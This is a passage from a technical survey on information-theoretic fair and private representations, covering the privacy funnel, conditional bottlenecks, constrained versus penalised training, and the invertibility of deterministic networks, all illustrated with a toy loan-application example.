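If Z holds any information about X, the bracket is non-zero for some x and z, and the equation is a linear dependence among the distributions p(s|x). Conversely, suppose some weights c(x), not all zero, satisfy Σ_x c(x) p(s|x) = 0 for every s. Adding these equations over s gives Σ_x c(x) = 0. The lender can then build a Z with two equally likely values, with p(x|z) = p(x) + t c(x) for one and p(x) − t c(x) for the other, where t > 0 is small enough to keep every probability positive. This Z holds information about X but none about S.

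For example, suppose the form contains only a postcode, and 20%, 50% and 80% of people have S = 1 in three equally common postcodes. The distribution of S in the 50% postcode is the average of the other two, so the three distributions are linearly dependent. Let Z record only whether an applicant lives in the 50% postcode. Half of the people have S = 1 either way, so Z leaks nothing about S, and it keeps 0.918 bits of the postcode's 1.585 bits of information. If the town had only the 20% and 80% postcodes, the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) would be linearly independent, and any Z that held information about the postcode would leak information about S.

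Images and long forms have far more possible values than S does, so in principle the condition nearly always holds. But the condition doesn't guarantee that the surviving information is useful. Living in the middle postcode, for example, may have nothing to do with repayment.

An encoder that only adds noise may also be unable to reach zero leakage without destroying everything. Asoodeh and Calmon work out the case in which X and S are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ and the encoder adds Gaussian noise to X. A Z that keeps r bits about X then leaks

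−½ log₂(1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2r)))

bits about S. With ρ = 0.4, X itself holds 0.126 bits about S, and a Z noisy enough to keep just 1 bit about X still leaks 0.092 bits.

### Adding an unwanted variable to the bottleneck

A lender that knows its target can keep information about Y and add a charge for leakage. Chechik and Tishby, in *Extracting Relevant Structures with Side Information*, proposed to minimise

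I(Z;X) + γ I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;Y),

which is the bottleneck with one more term. Their motive wasn't fairness. Data often contain several competing structures, and it can be easier to point to an unwanted one than to describe the wanted one. Someone looking for genes linked to a disease, for example, can use data from healthy tissue as the unwanted variable, so that patterns found in all tissue drop out.

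In one test, words were grouped to separate messages from two newsgroups with very similar subjects, PC hardware and Mac hardware. Using messages from science newsgroups as the unwanted variable raised the accuracy from about 55% to about 63%.

For the toy lender, the compression term and the leakage term favor different encoders. The three-value encoder and the one that blanks 40% of the entries both keep 0.6 bits about repayment. The three-value encoder carries 0.281 more bits about X but leaks 0.071 fewer bits, so it has the lower total only if γ is about 4 or more.

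### Keeping only what S does not supply

Gupta and colleagues argue that when Y and S are related, keeping I(Z;Y) directly contradicts minimising I(Z;S), because some of the information about Y is also information about S. They instead maximise I(Z;Y|S) while limiting leakage to at most ε. The toy encoders compare as follows, in bits.

| Output | I(Z;X) | I(Z;S) | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;Y∣S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
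| The whole form | 1.881 | 1 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Y | 1 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Y for 60%, a blank for the rest | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.6 | 0.529 |
| Three values | 0.881 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.881 |

The three-value encoder has the same I(Z;Y|S) as Y itself. The conflict no longer appears in the objective, but it remains for a vendor who sees only Z and still predicts repayment correctly for 80% of applicants. I(Z;Y|S) measures what a vendor could learn about Y from Z if it also knew S, and once a vendor uses S, the independence of Z from S no longer limits its decisions.

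The chain rule shows what the substitution changes:

I(Z;Y|S) = I(Z;Y) − I(Z;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

The conditional term includes a penalty for leakage, as intended, but it also rises with I(Z;S|Y), which measures the violation of equalized odds. For an extreme example, suppose half of each group repays. Then Z = Y and Z = S XOR Y both leak nothing and both have I(Z;Y|S) = 1 bit, but a vendor who sees only S XOR Y learns nothing about repayment. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving their own XOR example, and defend their choice with experimental results.

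Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, make the same substitution in the privacy funnel. Their conditional privacy funnel minimises I(Z;S) subject to I(Z;X|S) ≥ β. They object that the original funnel counts information about X as useful even when it is also information about S. The identity shows where this matters, because the funnel's penalised form is

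I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;X) = (1 − λ) I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;X|S).

With λ below 1, this objective is a conditional funnel with weight λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 1, the penalty for leakage vanishes, and the three-value encoder scores the same as the whole form. Above 1, more leakage improves the score, whereas the conditional funnel penalizes leakage at every weight.

If the lender knows the target, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues propose what they call the conditional fairness bottleneck:

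minimise I(Z;S) + I(Z;X|S,Y) subject to I(Z;Y|S) ≥ β.

The added term, I(Z;X|S,Y), is the information that Z carries about X beyond what S and Y provide. Minimising it removes details from Z that are irrelevant to the target.

### Compressing for a decoder that knows S

The identity turns both conditional problems back into compression problems. The penalised form of the conditional funnel becomes

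I(Z;S) − λ I(Z;X|S) = I(Z;X) − (1 + λ) I(Z;X|S),

and that of the conditional fairness bottleneck becomes I(Z;X) − (1 + λ) I(Z;Y|S). Neither of these expressions contains the leakage. To pursue them, one compresses Z while a decoder tries to reconstruct X, or predict Y, from Z and S together. Any bits about S in Z are then a waste, because the decoder already has them.

*Fair Representations by Compression* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2021) builds a method on this idea. Its encoder turns X into a string of bits, its loss penalises the information in the string, and its decoder receives the string and S. In the toy example, both encoders keep 0.881 bits about Y given S, but Z = Y carries 1 bit about X while the three-value encoder carries only 0.881. Minimising I(Z;X) therefore selects the three-value encoder, which leaks nothing, whereas it selected an encoder that leaks when the retained term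 was I(Z;Y).

In penalised form, the privacy funnel with λ below 1, the conditional funnel and Gitiaux and Rangwala's method are all the same problem. Up to a constant factor, each minimises

w I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

for some w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the expression is the leakage itself, which a constant Z minimises. At w = 0 nothing counts except preserving X.

These equivalences require an encoder that sees only X. If S is not part of X and the encoder gets it as an extra input, the leakage gains a term, I(Z;S|X), that the objective doesn't count. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest that this is why two earlier methods did badly in their comparison on the Adult census data. A random forest could predict sex from those methods' representations with 79% to 95% accuracy. With their own representations, it reached only 60% to 64%, less than the 67% from always guessing the larger group.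 This doesn't show that the information is gone, because a different kind of attacker might still recover it.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, put most of these objectives in one notation and added another, which keeps information about both X and Y beyond what S supplies. The new objective suits a lender that knows the outcomes of only a few loans, because the term for X can use every record, even though the term for Y can use only the labelled ones. They trained over 6,000 models on four tabular datasets but could not learn useful representations from smaller datasets, such as one with about 1,000 records. They also warn that mathematically equivalent objectives can produce systems that behave very differently, because training replaces the information terms with approximations.

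*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the conditional fairness bottleneck to data about linked people or items. It keeps the limit on I(Z;Y|S) and adds a compression term for each of three views of the data: the features of each person or item, the links between them, and the features after they have spread along the links.

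The table lists the main objectives, and its last column gives their penalised forms, with the identity used to replace I(Z;S). Gupta and colleagues cap the leakage and maximise the retained term, which leads to the same kind of penalised form.

| Problem | Minimise | Keep a set amount of | Penalised form without I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck (Tishby and colleagues) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) − λ I(Z;Y) |
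| Bottleneck with side information (Chechik and Tishby) | I(Z;X) + γ I(Z;S) | I(Z;Y) | (1 + γ) I(Z;X) − γ I(Z;X∣S) − λ I(Z;Y) |
| Privacy funnel (Makhdoumi and colleagues) | I(Z;S) | I(Z;X) | (1 − λ) I(Z;X) − I(Z;X∣S) |
| Conditional privacy funnel (Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues) | I(Z;S) | I(Z;X∣S) | I(Z;X) − (1 + λ) I(Z;X∣S) |
| Compression for a decoder given S (Gitiaux and Rangwala) | I(Z;X) | I(Z;X∣S) | w I(Z;X) − I(Z;X∣S), with w below 1 |
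| Target information beyond S (Gupta and colleagues) | I(Z;S) | I(Z;Y∣S) | I(Z;X) − I(Z;X∣S) − λ I(Z;Y∣S) |
| Conditional fairness bottleneck (Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues) | I(Z;S) + I(Z;X∣S,Y) | I(Z;Y∣S) | I(Z;X) − (1 + λ) I(Z;Y∣S) |
| Conditional funnel with side information (Machado de Freitas and Geiger) | I(Z;S) | I(Z;X∣S) and I(Z;Y∣S) | I(Z;X) − (1 + γ) I(Z;X∣S) − λ I(Z;Y∣S) |

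## Hard limits and penalties: solving the constrained problem

Each of these objectives contains a number that somebody has to choose. For the privacy funnel, the lender can state the task in three ways:

- minimise I(Z;S) subject to I(Z;X) ≥ β;
- maximise I(Z;X) subject to I(Z;S) ≤ ε;
- minimise the weighted sum λ I(Z;S) − I(Z;X).

Here λ multiplies the leakage. In the penalised funnel in the table above, the weight multiplies the retained information instead, so it equals 1/λ. On the toy form, β = 1 bit and ε = 0.119 bits lead to the same point on the lower edge of the region, but the lender has to know different things to set each number.

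To set ε, the lender has to decide how much a recipient may learn about S. ε ranges from 0 to I(X;S), which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no attribute, and each value sets an upper limit on the parity gap. At least one encoder always satisfies the constraint, because a constant Z reveals nothing about S.

To set β, the lender has to know how many bits about X its recipients will need and how many X contains, since no encoder can meet a β that is too high. The toy form contains 1.881 bits, but nobody knows the entropy of a chest X-ray, much of which is presumably noise.

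The weight λ is the number of bits about X that the lender would give up to remove one bit of leakage. To choose the λ that gives a particular leakage, the lender would need the slope of the trade-off curve at that point, and so would need to know the curve. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of penalties in deep learning generally. They argue that because a coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the level of the penalized quantity, a bad choice means solving the wrong problem, and a coefficient that works for one task or architecture may fail on another.

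### Why the problem is not convex

In a convex minimisation problem, the average of two allowed solutions is also allowed, and it scores no worse than the average of their scores. Every local optimum is then a global one. To average two encoders, one tosses a coin for each applicant to choose which encoder to apply, and keeps the result secret. By the data processing inequality, hiding the result cannot increase the leakage, so the averaged encoder leaks no more than the two do on average. Leakage is therefore a convex function of the encoder, which makes it easier to minimise.

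I(Z;X) is convex for the same reason, and here that causes trouble. Let one encoder output Y and another output Y with 0 and 1 swapped. Each keeps 1 bit about X. Their average outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability for every applicant and keeps nothing. The encoders that keep at least β bits therefore don't form a convex set. (The region of reachable points is convex only because Z includes the result of the coin toss there.)

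Putting the limit on the leakage doesn't make the problem easier. The encoders that leak at most ε bits form a convex set, but the lender has to maximise a convex function over it, which can have many separate local maxima. The weighted sum is a difference of two convex functions and is generally neither convex nor concave.

A search that never violates a hard limit can get stuck at a poor solution. In the earlier example, three postcodes are equally common, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the people in them have S = 1. Suppose Z has two values and must keep at least 0.9 bits about the postcode, which requires it to single out one postcode almost perfectly. Singling out the 50% postcode leaks nothing, while singling out either of the others leaks about 0.13 bits. To move gradually from one of these solutions to another, the encoder must at some point split one postcode evenly between the two values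 of Z, and it then keeps at most 0.667 bits. A gradual search that starts by singling out the 20% or 80% postcode therefore can't reach the solution that leaks nothing without violating the limit.

Gradient descent on the weighted sum can also get stuck at a poor solution. With only the 20% and 80% postcodes and λ = 3, an encoder that ignores the input and outputs a fair coin toss scores 0. One that passes on the postcode scores 3 × 0.278 − 1 = −0.17, which is better because lower scores are preferred. But an encoder whose output matches the postcode 60% of the time scores +0.002, slightly worse than the coin toss. Gradient descent that starts close to the coin toss will therefore return to it, and a freshly initialised encoder may well start there.

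Specialised solvers for the funnel have the same limitation. Huang and El Gamal's *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel* (2024) exploits the difference-of-convex structure and reports better trade-offs than earlier solvers. It proves convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and the coin toss is such a point. *A Linearly Convergent Douglas-Rachford Splitting Solver for Markovian Information-Theoretic Optimization Problems* (2022) gives a similar local guarantee.

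### Points that no weight can reach

Even a perfect optimiser can't reach every trade-off by varying λ. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the region of reachable points until it touches. If the region's edge has a straight stretch with the same slope as the line, the line touches the whole stretch.

The toy form has such an edge, where leakage stays at zero up to 0.881 bits about X and then rises by one bit for each further bit. Any λ above 1 selects the corner at 0.881 bits, any λ below 1 selects the whole form, and at λ = 1 these two points tie with everything between them. A lender who tunes λ to get 0.1 bits of leakage will see the leakage jump from 0 to 1 bit.

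Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found this problem in the ordinary bottleneck, for any target that is a function of the input. Suppose one maximises I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;X) with λ between 0 and 1. Since Z can't carry more information about Y than about X,

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;X) ≤ (1 − λ) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − λ) H(Y),

and Z = Y attains this maximum for every such λ. All the intermediate compressions, such as passing on Y for 60% of applicants and a blank for the rest, are optimal only at λ = 1, where they tie. If Y is merely close to a function of X, all the solutions crowd around the same corner. Many classification datasets are of this kind, because each input appears once, with one label.

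They confirmed it on images of handwritten digits, using a network that passed each image through a bottleneck of two noisy units. Varying λ produced only three outcomes: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and a collapse into a single cluster. The collapse occurred at λ ≈ 0.45 instead of the predicted 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation.

They fix this by squaring the I(Z;X) term, maximising I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;X)². The penalty for one more bit is then 2λ I(Z;X), which rises as Z keeps more, so it equals the bit's contribution to I(Z;Y) at only one point. On the digits, this gave ten, six, three and one clusters as λ increased, but the clusters were not meaningful. One run put eight digits together and left 1 and 7 on their own, and other runs with the same λ grouped the digits differently.

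Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any increasing, strictly convex function can replace the square. If the shape of the curve is known, they can also calculate how much compression each weight gives. If it isn't, they use a penalty that grows like exp(200 (I(Z;X) − r)), which is negligible below the level r but so steep above it that it is effectively a hard limit. Across a range of weights, training with this penalty ended near the chosen level, which was 2 bits for the digits and 16 bits for a set of questions.

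Squaring the leakage in the penalty would also fix the toy funnel. The best encoder then leaks 1/(2λ) bits, so λ = 5 gives the 0.1 bits that no weight could reach with the unsquared penalty. But the squared penalty grows very slowly near zero leakage, so no finite weight brings the leakage to zero.

A penalty works even less well when the trade-off curve is concave. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The possible pairs (sin x, cos x) form a quarter circle, and minimising cos x plus a weighted sin x gives only its ends. A weight below 1 gives sin x = 1, whatever the limit, and a weight above 1 gives sin x = 0. This can't happen with unrestricted encoders, because a biased coin toss can select between two encoders, and recording the result in Z achieves any point on the line between their positions on the trade-off plot.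 A real network may be unable to represent the toss. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that theirs could not, because it adds the same kind of noise to every input.

### Why a finite weight stops short of independence

Suppose the lender knows its target and minimises λ I(Z;S) − I(Z;Y). On the toy form, the three-value encoders are the best available. If the middle value has probability w, the leakage increases at the rate

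1 + log₂(1 − 0.3/(1 − w))

per extra bit kept about Y. At w = 0.4, where the leakage is zero, this rate is 1 + log₂ 0.5 = 0. The first step away from independence costs nothing to first order, so the lender takes it at any finite λ and stops only when the rate reaches 1/λ.

| λ | Kept about Y | Leakage | Largest parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.119 bits | 40 points |
| 3 | 0.811 bits | 0.040 bits | 21 points |
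| 10 | 0.646 bits | 0.0024 bits | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 0.604 bits | 0.00002 bits | 0.4 points |

Close to zero leakage, the gain in information about Y is about 0.91 times the square root of the leakage. A leakage of 0.0001 bits allows a gain of 0.009 bits about repayment, a ratio of 91 to one. At a leakage of 0.000001 bits, the ratio is more than 900 to one. The ratio grows without limit as leakage approaches zero, so it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty per bit of leakage.

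This doesn't happen in every problem. When the retained term is I(Z;X), the toy form's edge has a sharp corner at zero leakage because the form reveals S, and any λ above 1 gives exactly zero leakage. Asoodeh and Calmon show that the funnel's curve is smooth if every input is compatible with every value of S, as is probably true of most forms without an S box. If Z can then keep some information at zero leakage, the curve rises from zero with zero slope, and a finite weight again overshoots. If Z can keep nothing at zero leakage, a large weight may reach independence only by making Z useless. In the example with two postcodes, a constant encoder is optimal for every λ above 3.6.

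The trouble comes partly from penalizing leakage rather than the parity gap. The concavity argument, applied to the overlap between the two groups' distributions of Z, shows that an encoder on the toy form can keep at most 0.6 bits plus the largest parity gap, written as a fraction. A penalty on that gap with a weight above 1 would therefore bring it to exactly zero, but a penalty on leakage can't, because leakage shrinks with the square of the gap.

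### Letting training find the weight

Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, proposed that the user should choose ε and that training should find λ. They had in mind a data owner who releases representations to vendors with unknown tasks, and they posed the problem as

maximise I(Z;X|S) subject to I(Z;S) < ε.

Their encoder receives S as well as X. In principle this removes the conflict, since the rank of X within its group keeps all of H(X|S) and carries no information about S. Any trade-off in their experiments must therefore come from the networks, the approximations and the training.

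A network can't compute either information term directly, so they used substitutes. A decoder reconstructs X from Z and S, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the retained information. For the leakage, they used two estimates and set a separate limit on each. The first is a guaranteed but loose upper bound, and limiting it also limits the retained information. The second is tighter but relies on an adversary.

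They then showed that four earlier methods minimise approximately the same weighted sum with fixed weights. Zemel and colleagues, Edwards and Storkey (2015) and Madras and colleagues (2018) put no weight on the loose bound and a hand-tuned weight on their own measure of the difference between groups. Louizos and colleagues (2015) did the same, but put a weight of 1 on the loose bound. When λ is fixed, ε does not affect the solution, because λ(I(Z;S) − ε) differs from λ I(Z;S) only by a constant. A user who wants a certain ε therefore has to try different weights, retraining each time.

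Song and colleagues instead update each weight during training:

λ ← λ + η (estimated leakage − ε),

where η is a step size. The weight grows while the estimate exceeds the limit and shrinks when there is room to spare. They started the weights at 1 and kept them between 0.01 and 100.

They tested the method on three datasets: German credit records (1,000 people, with S an age threshold), the Adult census data (over 40,000 people, with S as sex) and the Heritage Health data (over 60,000 patients, with S as 18 combinations of age and sex). The estimates stayed below their limits. On Adult, the parity gap of a vendor's classifier rose as they relaxed ε, while on the German data it was very low throughout.

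For each of four values of ε, they compared one run of their method with a grid of 25 fixed-weight runs. The single run retained more information with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. In another test on Adult, they set limits of 0.1 on independence, equalized odds and equal opportunity together. Doubling the fixed weights until all the limits held took 12 times as much computation as their method and retained less information. Their method retained 9.94 units with the loose bound capped at 10, so the cap probably determined how much Z kept.

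Varying how often the adversary trained, from 1 to 10 updates per encoder update, gave these results.

| | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, retained | 10.46 | 10.94 | 9.75 | 9.54 |
| Adult, leakage (limit 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Health, retained | 16.60 | 16.47 | 16.65 | 16.75 |
| Health, leakage (limit 0.30) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Song and colleagues suggest that more updates bring the leakage closer to its limit. That is true on Health, but on Adult the leakage moved away from the limit.

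When trained for parity alone on Adult, Madras and colleagues' method still had a smaller parity gap than Song and colleagues' method with several limits (2.9 points against 5.7). But its measured violation of equalized odds was about twice as large (0.244 against 0.123).

The limits were loose. Song and colleagues don't give units, but if they used natural logarithms, as most neural network code does, a limit of 0.10 is 0.14 bits. For two groups of equal size, that allows a parity gap of up to 44 percentage points. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee the small gaps they measured, which are specific to the classifiers they tried.

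### What the convexity result covers

Song and colleagues describe their framework as "strongly convex in distribution space" and prove strong duality, meaning that the best score under the limits equals the best score of the weighted sum at the right weights. Their proof applies to the substitute problem, which uses a decoder and approximate leakage terms. It can't rely on convexity in the original problem, because that problem maximises a convex function, I(Z;X|S).

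The proof has a gap even for the substitute. It shows that the reconstruction loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder, and in the decoder for a fixed encoder, but this route to strong duality requires convexity in both jointly. Swapping the labels gives a counterexample. One encoder sets Z to Y, and its decoder outputs Z unchanged. The other sets Z to Y with 0 and 1 swapped, and its decoder swaps them back. Both pairs recover Y perfectly, with zero loss. Averaging the two encoders and the two decoders gives a Z that is random regardless of Y and a decoder that gives each label probability 1/2, so the loss is 1 bit.

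The conclusion still holds for the original problem, but for a different reason. Choosing between two encoders by a coin toss and recording the toss in Z again averages their leakage and their retained information, so the most that Z can retain is a concave function of ε. Strong duality follows because the constant encoder also satisfies any positive limit strictly. But this argument requires unrestricted encoders, and it does not show whether gradient descent will find the best one. The right weight also does not always identify the right encoder. For the funnel on the toy form, the right weight for a limit of 0.1 bits is λ = 1, where an encoder that leaks 0.1 bits ties with one that leaks a full bit.

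### Oscillating weights and how to damp them

Such ties can keep the weight λ from settling. Suppose the toy lender sets ε = 0.1 bits in the funnel and finds the best encoder after each update of λ. While λ is below 1, the best encoder passes on the whole form and leaks 1 bit, so λ rises until it exceeds 1. The best encoder then leaks nothing, so λ falls again. The encoder keeps alternating between these two corners and never leaks 0.1 bits.

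*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) studies this behaviour in general. Simple weight updates often oscillate, and they may miss some local solutions. An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the loss. On the toy form, this makes the penalty per bit depend on how much leaks, so the encoder settles at 0.1 bits, much as it does with a squared term. Many practitioners prefer to leave the loss unchanged and add a term to the weight update that is proportional to the change in the violation since the last step. If the violation is already shrinking, the weight then rises more slowly and doesn't overshoot.

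Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two remedies are equivalent when the network takes one gradient step per weight update, and that both can then converge to every well-behaved local solution. Stronger damping reduces the oscillation but can make the problem harder to solve numerically.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

*Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), by Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, called constrained optimisation in neural networks "highly challenging" and used a weighted sum instead. That judgement now looks too pessimistic. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes alternating updates of the network and the weights as the standard scheme for constrained deep learning, and Ramirez and colleagues cite applications including fairness across 100 subgroups and safety thresholds for language models.

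Ramirez and colleagues also compared the approaches directly by training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive weight, 15 runs hit the target. The adaptive runs reached 84% accuracy, while the fixed weight that came closest to the target gave 74%. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight. In an experiment on sparse networks, finding such a weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs only one run. The adaptive weight added about 5% to the training time in the first experiment and under 2% in the second.

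Their other argument is about accountability. A stated limit is a claim that others can check, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and that a limit met on the training data may fail on new data.

This is a good argument for a hard limit when a lender has promised its customers a maximum leakage. But the experiments used constraints that a program can measure directly, such as the share of weights that are zero. A program can only estimate leakage, so a limit on it is only as reliable as the estimate.

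### Reconstruction in place of retained information

The limit I(Z;X) ≥ β has a measurement problem too. Cerrato and colleagues note that earlier work usually replaced it with a reconstruction loss, which measures how badly a decoder recovers X from Z. If the decoder gives probabilities q(x|z), its average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so

I(Z;X) ≥ H(X) − average of log₂ (1/q(x|z)).

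A low loss therefore proves that Z retains information, but the loss can also be high when Z retains information, if the decoder is too weak to extract it. Since H(X) is usually unknown, the lender can tell which of two encoders has the better guarantee, but not whether either one meets a given β.

Many systems instead use squared error, which depends on the units. Suppose a form has two independent columns, one coded as −10 or 10 and the other as −1 or 1, with all values equally likely. Each column holds 1 bit. If Z can keep only one, keeping the first column leaves a squared error of 1, while keeping the second leaves 100. The encoder will therefore drop the second column even if that is the one that predicts repayment. For the same reason, an encoder could drop a lesion that covers a few pixels of a medical scan. Machado de Freitas and Geiger rescaled the losses for numerical and categorical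 columns to balance them, but this doesn't identify which columns matter.

Reconstruction can also work directly against removing S. On the toy form, a decoder that sees only the three-value Z has 1 bit of uncertainty left about X, so a reconstruction loss pushes the encoder to put S back into Z. Song et al. and Machado de Freitas and Geiger both avoid this by also giving S to the decoder.

A powerful decoder brings a different risk, that it models the data without using Z. Song and colleagues raise this about Louizos and colleagues' method, which adds the reconstruction loss and the loose bound with equal weight. Even with perfect approximations, the total is

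H(X|Z,S) + I(Z;X,S) = H(X|S) + I(Z;S).

The retained information has cancelled out. Among encoders that leak nothing, one that ignores its input scores as well as one that keeps everything.

In *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) avoid reconstruction. They train a speech encoder to match pieces of the same recording and to distinguish them from pieces of other recordings by the same speaker. Representing the speaker doesn't help with this task. Compared with the usual method, which draws the other recordings from all speakers, theirs raised accuracy at recognising speech sounds from 63.6% to 64.3% and lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming the speaker from 93.4% to 71.2%. With 251 speakers, a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time, so most of the leakage probably remained. The objective doesn't penalise information about S, and features that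 distinguish one speaker's recordings from each other may also identify the speaker.

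## Why deterministic networks defeat the objective, and what noise and quantisation change

The privacy funnel minimises I(Z;S) while keeping I(Z;X) at or above β. A deterministic network tends to make both quantities useless for training. I(Z;X) is usually infinite, so every encoder satisfies the constraint. I(Z;S) often stays the same when the weights change, so its gradient is zero. These two problems have different causes, although people often confuse them, and I(Z;S) is always finite when S has finitely many values.

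### Infinite retained information

Suppose X is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs Z = X/2. Each binary digit of Z after the first reveals one binary digit of X, which adds 1 bit of information. X has infinitely many digits, so I(Z;X) is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the encoder divided by a million.

Each neuron in a network applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to a weighted sum of its inputs. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove that I(Z;X) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input has a continuous part and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, as tanh and the sigmoid are. "Almost every" means that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being exceptions.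 The result holds even if the layer is much narrower than the input, because a single real number can hold any amount of information.

The constraint I(Z;X) ≥ β therefore never binds. Setting β to 1 bit or to a million bits allows the same encoders, including one that copies a single measurement from a patient's record at full precision and discards the rest.

I(Z;S) can't exceed H(S), which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no attribute. Cerrato and colleagues were therefore wrong to argue in 2022 that I(Z;S) is also infinite because tanh and the sigmoid are one-to-one and real-valued. Amjad and Geiger apply the same bound to a class label Y. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) calls estimating I(Z;X) in a deterministic network "problematic, if not futile", but notes that information about a label with finitely many classes is finite and that a suitable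 estimator can approximate it.

### Leakage that ignores the weights

Training a network to minimise I(Z;S) may not change it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) presents an impossibility theorem: in a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions, I(Z;S) = I(X;S) at every layer. If different inputs always give different outputs, X can be computed from Z. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions, so Z contains exactly as much information about S as X does.

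We can see how this affects training with the toy lender's form if one neuron outputs Z = tanh(Y + wS), where w is a weight the lender can adjust.

| w | Leakage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 bits |
| 1 | 0.7 bits |
| −1 | 0.3 bits |
| any other value | 1 bit |

At w = 0.001 the four possible forms still give four different outputs, so S can be recovered exactly from Z. Moving w from 0.5 towards 0 therefore does not improve the objective until w is exactly 0. Amjad and Geiger show that this happens whenever X has finitely many values. The information terms then change only when two inputs start or stop sharing an output, so they are piecewise constant in the weights and their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

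### Testing the theorem's premises

One-to-one activation functions don't make a layer one-to-one, because the weights mix the inputs before the activation function applies. If all the weights are zero, Z is constant and carries no information. In the toy example, setting w = 0 removes the S column. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and how much of it still holds depends on the data and the width of the layer.

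Two other problems with the theorem do not affect its conclusion. It assumes a chain S → Y → X → Z, so the input X contains no information about S beyond what Y contains. A form with a box for S breaks this assumption, but the proof never uses it. The proof's claim that X and Z have equal entropy is wrong for continuous variables, since halving X lowers its entropy by 1 bit. But the entropy within each group falls by the same amount, so the two changes cancel in the mutual information.

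If X has finitely many possible values, the result holds for almost all weights. For any two different inputs, the weights that give them the same sum have probability zero. There are only finitely many such pairs, so for almost all weights even a single neuron keeps every input distinct. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) state the corresponding result for the target, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*.

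*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training doesn't lead transformers, the networks behind most language models, to the exceptional weights that remove S. Each step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the distribution of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a set of zero volume. Different prompts therefore still have different representations after any finite number of steps, with probability one. The proof covers smooth activation functions and the usual loss for predicting text, so it would need to be checked for a loss with a leakage penalty. The paper also reports that in billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts had the same representation.

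They also showed that the information can be extracted in practice. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt exactly from one layer's outputs at all its positions, by trying possible words or word fragments at each position until one matches. A company that shares those outputs for a résumé has in effect shared the résumé. (Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work.)

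The result is much weaker for continuous data and a narrow layer. Suppose X consists of two measurements that are independent within each group, each with a standard deviation of 1 there. The first averages 1 in one group and −1 in the other, and the second has the same distribution in both. Let Z = tanh(aX₁ + bX₂), with a² + b² = 1. With groups of equal size, the best guess of the group S from Z is right 84% of the time at a = 1, 69% at a = 0.5 and 50% at a = 0. The leakage falls smoothly to zero as a does, so its gradient is useful, although I(Z;X) is infinite for every a. If the layer is at least as wide as the input, almost all weights make it one-to-one, and the theorem applies again.

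A sample from this population behaves differently from the population. Among 1,000 people, everyone almost surely has a different Z, so Z determines S within the sample, even at a = 0. The same would be true if S were assigned to each person afterwards by a coin flip. The theorem is correct about such a sample, but we can't infer from this whether a recipient could guess S for a new applicant.

The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle for text and for forms with a limited set of answers, but a much smaller one for a narrow layer whose inputs are continuous measurements. Cerrato and colleagues note that even where the theorem applies, moving the groups' representations closer together may make S harder for a classifier to predict, although the leakage hasn't changed.

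### ReLU and finite precision

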